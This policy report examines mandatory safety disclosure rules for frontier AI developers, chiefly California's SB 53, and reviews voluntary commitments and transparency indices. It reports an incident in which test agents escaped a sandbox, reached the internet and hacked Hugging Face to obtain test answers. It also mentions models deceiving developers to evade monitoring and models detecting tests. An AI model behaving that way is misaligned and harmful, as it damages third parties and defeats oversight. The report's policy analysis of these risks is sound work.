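# Mandatory disclosure of safety information by frontier AI developers: motives, design and durability

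## What is safety disclosure, and who now has to make it?

Safety disclosure in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a company building highly capable models tells the public or a government how it looks for severe dangers in them, what it has found and what has gone wrong. Some companies began doing this voluntarily. California has required it by law since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois will require it from the start of 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. The rules bind few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are among those that must register with New York by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

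### Frontier models and who understands them

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that its developer trains on a broad body of data and that people can use for many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so California's legislators used computation as a proxy in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The Act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations of training, including those used when the developer later trains an existing model further. A company that trains or starts to train a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer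 and has the heaviest duties.

The threshold is a rough proxy. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that outside analysts then placed only a few models above it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could keep other risky models below the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions are still appropriate.

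SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS.

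Anyone can buy access to a released model and probe it, but only the developer sees how the training went, runs the first tests and holds the versions that never reach customers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a major gap between what companies and governments know about the technology, and they think it may widen. Developers will probably be the first and most expert users of their own models. Their in-house versions will mostly be more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

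An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. Its researchers had switched off the filters that block such activity in the public products and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Agents running on these models (AI programs that carry out chains of actions on their own) exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The public learned on 21 July that the agents were OpenAI's, because OpenAI disclosed it. Writing that same month, Arnold and Llerena could list what outsiders still needed to know, such as how hard the sandbox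 had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received and how OpenAI had noticed, but they could not answer these questions.

### The four disclosures

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and what it does then. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, quotes the passage on warning governments from one such plan, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for an ability that could do severe harm without countermeasures. If the company assesses that a model has reached such a level and poses "an unmitigated and material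 risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities. The company therefore judges for itself whether these conditions are met, and it commits only to trying to share the information.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many of them already published with new models. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI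 may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on this allegation. The Midas Project could make it only because it could compare a public commitment with the published documents.

An incident report is made after a critical safety incident, and SB 53 lists four kinds. Three require that harm has already occurred: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model) and death or injury results; a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm; or a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies,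 a plain statement of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally.

The best-known incident notice so far is the one OpenAI (2026) published on its website on 21 July about the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July the company added the names of the outside firms and research groups helping with the review. The notice appears to have been voluntary. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had said only that the law arguably did not apply.

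The assessment of internal use covers models that a company's own staff run, whether or not the public ever gets them. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the unreleased model in the July episode because it had not deployed the model to customers. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. That wording covers only the assessments a developer makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that where a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it less rigorously or to skip it.

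### What the public sees and what only officials see

Public disclosure means information that anyone can read. Confidential reporting means information that goes only to a public authority. People often use "transparency" for both, which hides how much of the system the public never sees. In California the four disclosures divide evenly:

| Disclosure | Who must make it | When | Who receives it |
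|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
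| Summary of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |

The office receives both kinds of confidential report through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so citizens and journalists cannot obtain them with a records request. Instead, the public will get an annual report on incidents, beginning in 2027, with the information aggregated and the companies' names removed.

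A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York will similarly require large developers to publish their frameworks but submit internal-use summaries to the state each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

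### How disclosure differs from other regulation

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it builds or sells a product. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. SB 53 requires no licence, so a company that has published the required documents may release its model without government approval.

Liability instead lets a court hold a company responsible after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A state can bring such claims against companies in any industry. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely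 and to pay for its violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large frontier developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report what the law requires or makes false or misleading statements, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

A binding safety standard specifies what a company must do or how safe its product must be. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, contained one in its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and standards, but it requires more than disclosure. Once a large developer has published its safety framework, it must comply with it, and the attorney general can enforce that duty. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fortune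 (2026), covering an earlier complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, quoted a description of this arrangement: the company picks its own safety plan and may change it, but may not violate it or lie about it.

California may go further. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 the state recommended new legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

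### From voluntary promises to law

The first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In May 2024 a larger group, 20 companies by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on published safety frameworks. California's legislature tried to go much further that year with SB 1047, which combined safety duties with yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which was published in June 2025 and recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect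 on 1 January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits from 2028. In Europe the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. According to the lawyer Tam, in *United States*, the US federal government still relied on voluntary arrangements in late November 2026, while several bills with mandatory requirements were pending in Congress.

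This history leaves three questions open. The first is why governments asked companies to describe their safety work instead of telling them what to do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) gives the official reasoning, which is that rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy and rules written too late may leave people exposed, so the state first makes companies produce evidence. The veto suggests that politics also played a part. The second question is whether disclosure works, and the early signs are mixed at best. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The third is whether the rules will last. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws, and his administration has asked Congress for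 a light federal law that would preempt (override) them.

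## Why would a government require disclosure instead of setting safety standards?

A government can write a good safety standard only if it knows roughly what makes a product safe. California's building code limits the steps of a household staircase to 7.5 inches in height, and the code took much trial and error to develop. Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for an AI model that might help an attacker or escape its operator's control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which uses the building code as an example of successful regulation, calls current methods of testing AI models nascent and ad hoc. Disclosure requires less knowledge from the state, because officials only have to decide what to ask the companies.

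Politics also played a part. Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The stated reasons for disclosure vary in strength, but they still matter because New York and Illinois have followed California's approach.

### Rules that produce evidence

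The central problem in the California Report is the "evidence dilemma", which it takes from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits may have no time to prepare if models suddenly become much more capable.

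When the California working group wrote in June 2025, the dilemma applied to some dangers more than others. The evidence was already firm on scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, while it was growing but incomplete on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought the second group of dangers was decades away, while others expected harm to society at large within months.

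The working group proposed regulating in order to learn, under the motto "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to run and describe their own safety work, because they understand their models best, but enables others to check their claims through outside testing, whistleblower protections and incident reports. With this evidence, agencies can examine the AI systems they buy, legislators can judge whether companies' precautions are enough, and enforcement officials with few staff can concentrate on the weakest practices. California's legislators adopted much of this reasoning. In SB 53's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, they wrote that the state needed a law to track frontier research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks.

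Disclosure may not resolve the dilemma. It gives the government time to gather evidence, which helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm. The evidence must also be comparable across companies. The legislators called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act lets each developer define its own thresholds of danger, so officials may struggle to compare two companies' reports on the same danger.

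By November 2026, in SB 53's first year, Singer, Bateman and colleagues had written that risks once thought hypothetical had become serious, documented concerns, and California was already considering binding standards. This seems to be the intended sequence, with evidence first and rules later. However, the best-known piece of evidence, the break-in at Hugging Face, did not come from the law's duty to report incidents. The two companies announced it themselves.

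### Would developers disclose without a law?

A second motive is to correct the imbalance between what companies know and what everyone else knows. The California Report gives two examples from older industries. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on those dangers. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which had published safety frameworks and noted the need for transparency. Its concern is that AI companies, if they alone hold the evidence, can decide when everyone else learns of it.

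Unequal information does not by itself justify a law, because sellers may have good reason to reveal what they know. Grossman (1981) gave the classic version of this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom published a similar one the same year. Suppose buyers cannot see how good a product is, but sellers can prove it. Sellers with good news will publish it. Buyers will then think worse of those who stay silent, which gives the best of the silent sellers a reason to publish as well. Economists call this process unravelling.

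In a simple example, five developers have models with safety qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know these five values but not which model has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no developer publishes its model's quality, each model sells for the average, 60. If disclosure is free, the developers at 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. That leaves two with an average of 30, so the developer at 40 also publishes. Only the developer at 20 stays silent, and buyers can work out its model's quality.

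The result changes if it costs 15 to prepare and publish the proof. The three best developers still gain by disclosing. The developer at 40 does not, since disclosure would leave it with 25 and it can get 30 by staying silent alongside the developer at 20. The market settles as follows:

| Safety quality | Earns by disclosing | Earns by staying silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 30 | Disclose |
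| 80 | 65 | 30 | Disclose |
| 60 | 45 | 30 | Disclose |
| 40 | 25 | 30 | Stay silent |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | Stay silent |

A law could force the last two developers to publish. Publishing would cost them a total of 30, and its only direct effect would be to raise one model's price by 10 and lower the other's by 10. The law is worth its cost only if someone then behaves differently, for instance if buyers avoid the model rated 20 or its developer improves it.

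Frontier AI differs from this picture in several ways, most importantly in who gets hurt. The argument assumes that buyers will pay for safety. Buyers of a safer ladder have reason to, because they mainly protect themselves, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly harm people who never bought it. Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in. The California Report notes that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

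If buyers in the example pay for only a tenth of the safety quality, because most of the harm would fall on strangers, safety makes the best model worth only 8 more than the worst. No developer will spend 15 to prove its model's safety, so all five stay silent. They do so because buyers are unwilling to pay much for other people's protection, not because buyers have been fooled.

This is a good argument for a legal duty, but it weakens the idea that disclosure works by informing customers, because buyers who would not pay for a stranger's safety may still not pay for it after reading a risk report. The information has to reach people who bear the risk or act for those who do, such as voters, regulators, courts and insurers.

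Unravelling also requires proof that buyers can believe. For AI models, that proof usually comes from outside evaluators, who sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator, has called this a potential conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

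Before the laws, developers disclosed some safety information, but far from all of it. The California Report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they published. They averaged 47 percent on the risks of their models and 31 percent on what they did to reduce those risks. One would expect such partial disclosure if publishing is costly and buyers care only a little, but the scores do not prove that explanation.

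### Could a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Grossman's argument also assumes that sellers already know how good their products are. If they first have to find out, a duty to disclose may backfire. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that initially do not know how much harm their products will do. Each firm can pay for a test, at a cost that varies from firm to firm, and buyers cannot see whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers pay less when a firm is silent, but the discount is limited because the firm may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm cannot hide bad results, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms test.

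Suppose buyers would pay 100 for an AI model they know is safe and 40 for one they know is dangerous. If the two are equally likely, an untested model sells for 70. A test costs 5. A developer that tests and must disclose the result will receive either 100 or 40, an average of 70, which leaves 65 after the cost of the test. A developer that does not test keeps the full 70, so it does better by not testing, and the public learns nothing about the model's safety.

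Now suppose the duty is removed and half of all developers cannot afford the test. The other half test and publish only the good results. Of the models sold without a published result, two thirds are untested and one third have secretly failed a test, so buyers pay 60 for each. A developer that tests receives 100 or 60, an average of 75 after the cost of the test, while one that does not test receives 60, so testing is now profitable. But a developer that has found a danger can sell its model for 60 without telling anyone.

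Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra testing reveals enough good news to outweigh the bad news that stays hidden. The example above somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a duty to disclose reduces testing but need not end it. In their model, a firm can adjust its price and sales to what it learns, so a sufficiently cheap test is profitable even when the firm must publish the result.

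They also found that the choice of rule makes no difference in one case, when firms must compensate every victim whether or not the firm was careless. Buyers then do not need risk information, and firms build the expected harm into their prices. This result is of little help with frontier AI, because a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

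How much disclosure duties discourage testing in practice depends on why developers test. A company that sells a model to security teams has a commercial reason to measure how well the model finds software flaws, and will do so regardless of the law. Research into whether a model would deceive its own developer has less obvious commercial value, so if disclosure duties discourage any testing, they probably discourage this kind most. This is inferred from incentives rather than measured, but it is concerning because deception and loss of control are among the risks SB 53 is meant to reveal.

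A government could require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should also make them publish what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, so a firm could pass every required test and still not know about a danger that no official had thought of. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

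A list of required tests for AI models would probably go out of date faster than one for bicycles. Models can also often detect that someone is testing them, so the California Report warns that tests may underestimate the harm a model could do in ordinary use. This is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. Outsiders can still check whether a company ran the tests it described and restricted access as it promised. *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq, therefore goes too far in doubting whether anyone can verify such systems at all.

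SB 53 already contains a weak duty to test, because a large developer must follow its own framework. The developer cannot quietly stop testing, but it can choose how thoroughly to test. Arnold and Llerena saw this gap in the rule on internal use. Whistleblower protections help with a related weakness, which is that the state may be unable to discover what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell had to assume that it at least sometimes can, and employees are one of the few ways it could find out.

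OpenAI and most Californians surveyed have supported stronger duties than disclosure. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

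### Promises, warnings and public pressure

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made it standard practice to publish safety frameworks, but not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This gave legislators another reason to require disclosure, one that has little to do with markets. The Act makes the existing promises a legal duty and extends that duty to developers that had promised little. It also bans false or misleading statements, except those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

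Holding companies to their own promises is probably the most solid of the stated motives, because officials can see that a company skipped a promised step without knowing how to make a model safe. A voluntary promise is also weakest when keeping it would mean losing a lead over a competitor, which is when the public most needs it to hold. But every precise commitment now creates a possible violation, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate". The Act names ten subjects that a framework must cover, but it sets no minimum level of precision for any of them. The California Report raises the hope of the opposite effect, a "race to the top" in which careful companies stand out because others can verify their claims. That requires someone to reward the careful companies, which their customers may not do.

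According to the findings, incident reports have a different purpose, which is to let the authorities monitor a danger and respond to it. The reports can do this without changing any buyer's mind, because a police force or computer-security agency can act on a warning that would mean little to the public. Some warnings would also help attackers if a company published them. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

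The value of a warning depends on how quickly it arrives and what the recipient can do with it. SB 53 usually allows 15 days for a report, which is a long time if a model is still loose in someone else's network. California's expert group has recommended a general limit of 48 hours, according to CalMatters. It also recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown, which the governor's office presented as a new power. So the office that receives the reports today can pass on a warning but cannot use SB 53 to stop the model.

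The last motive is public accountability. The California Report argues that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and that governments have too few staff to look everywhere. Publication lets outsiders help look for problems, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about OpenAI's Astra models. The findings in SB 53 also list competition and public trust as expected benefits.

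Some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish more without changing their behavior. The working group took this concern seriously. It described transparency as a means to accountability that often needs verification to work, and it advised governments to plan concretely how they would use what companies disclose. SB 53 leaves later legislators to decide how much evidence would justify stricter rules. Until they decide, reports could accumulate for years with no effect on what companies are allowed to do.

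### Too early, or too little?

Some critics think even disclosure came too soon. Reporting duties may slow innovation, expose trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to attackers. An expert who believes catastrophe is decades away can reasonably ask why companies should take on these burdens now. The California Report itself advises policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The report also describes how early internet engineers designed the network for a small, trusted community, and how the resulting security flaws outlasted that community. The working group concluded from this history that governments should act early. But an early disclosure law can also lock in the wrong design, for instance by tying its main public report to a product's release when much of the danger may arise inside the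 company.

The working group replied that companies already produce most of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it should cost little. It also thought that because the industry's practices were so immature, governments could increase transparency without giving up much security or innovation. The reply is persuasive on cost, but if companies were going to publish the documents anyway, the law adds nothing. To be useful, it must make some companies publish more than they would have and make all of them disclose facts they would rather keep quiet, and those disclosures are the most likely to be costly. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the "too early" view where hacking is concerned, but they provide much less evidence about how likely the far larger catastrophes in SB 53's definition are.

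The opposite criticism is now more common in California. Bauer-Kahan argues that the state cannot let the industry "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Legislators partly conceded this in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. SB 53 left out the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. In February 2026, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

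They have returned only in part. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems and how. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit. Auditors do not have to register until 2029. California therefore requires developers to disclose safety information but leaves much of the verification optional.

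More ambitious plans would move the state from disclosure to direct control. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces the recommendations of 18 November 2026, which would have the state set baseline standards and require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters adds that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so developers could no longer choose their own.

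Under these plans someone must still decide what the baseline is, and that difficulty is what made disclosure attractive. Nobody has a good answer for a model's general safety, but the state may already know enough to set standards on narrower matters. An official need not understand everything a model can do to require that its developer demonstrate a working shutdown procedure, or run any test of its hacking skills on computers with no route to the internet. The case for standards is strongest on such matters, while disclosure remains more sensible where even the developers are unsure what to measure. The November recommendations are not yet law, and legislators could begin to introduce bills based on them on 7 December 2026.

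## What do developers disclose when no law compels them?

Until the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, AI developers' safety disclosures rested mainly on two sets of promises, one made to the White House in July 2023 and the other to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Companies faced no penalty under either set for breaking their promises. Most leading companies published something, but some documents came late, and many were too vague for an outsider to check.

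### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, including security risks and effects on society, such as bias. They also promised to share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another.

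Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promises at first covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model then released. A company behind the leaders could therefore release a new model without having to report on it. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation on the same issues took effect, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

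The Seoul commitments went further. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Each company would define when a risk became intolerable and explain what it would do then. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also promised to disclose how they carried out these commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company could decide for itself when this exception applied, but it would share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including its own government.

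To find out who had kept the White House promises, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores measure how much an outsider could confirm, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its weights well without describing how, and only one of the eight promises was about publishing reports.

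Whether companies met the Seoul deadline is easier to check. By February 2025 the UK government had added more signatories, bringing the total to the 20 that CSIS counted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that 12 companies had published a framework and that six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung, both original signatories, in neither group. Two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published a framework.

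Promises to inform governments privately were not clearly more reliable. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

### Has transparency declined?

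The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of voluntary disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities define 100 indicators and give a company one point for each on which it publishes enough information. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing how much computation the final training run used, and another for publishing the results of pre-release risk tests when it releases the model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first edition, and two more have followed.

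| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The average score rose and then fell, partly because the method changed each time. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 agreed. The reports could include information the companies had never published, and each company disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public gained this information because the researchers had asked for it. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rewrote many of the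 indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the drop in the average from 58 to 41 is not a clean measure of decline.

The newcomers do not account for all of the decline. Six companies scored in both years lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. The missing reports do not explain the pattern well either. Anthropic did not submit a report in 2025 and lost only 5 points, while Meta submitted one and lost 29. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

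Scores varied more between companies than the average did from year to year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Such large differences under the same conditions suggest that companies choose much of what they publish.

A company can score low on the index without hiding dangers, because only ten of the 100 indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the measures against them. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computation, and how people use their models, most of which has little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published the results of their risk tests but often left out the details others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed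 how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

### How much do the safety frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

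The median score was 18 percent. The table compares the results for some of the best-known companies with the change in their transparency scores.

| Company | Safety framework score | Change in Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | −5 points |
| OpenAI | 33% | −14 points |
| Meta | 21% | −29 points |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | −6 points |
| Amazon | 18% | −2 points |
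| xAI | 16% | First scored in 2025 |
| Mistral | No framework | −37 points |

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as an aspiration. Comparing AI companies with each other is fairer. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

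The frameworks are weakest in the parts an outsider most needs. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning, which makes it hard to establish that a model has exceeded the limit. Almost none described how they would look for dangers they had not already thought of. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for developing a company's own safety practices than for holding it to account.

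The researchers recorded whether a company promised a process, not whether the process was any good. A careful company will therefore score badly if it writes little, and good writing may give a careless company too high a score. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

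### Late, thin and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most intelligent model and said it was state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks. It was therefore probably powerful enough for the White House promises to cover it, even as originally worded. But Google published no system card with it. The newsletter Transformer accused the company of breaking its promises to the US government, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published such cards.

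Google said it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a model card when the model became generally available, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. This explanation did not cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available and had no card either. Google's most recent card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old.

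On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that further safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) reported that none had appeared. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said in the card that it would publish a fuller technical report once the model was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explained that Google also kept some safety findings for a separate audit.

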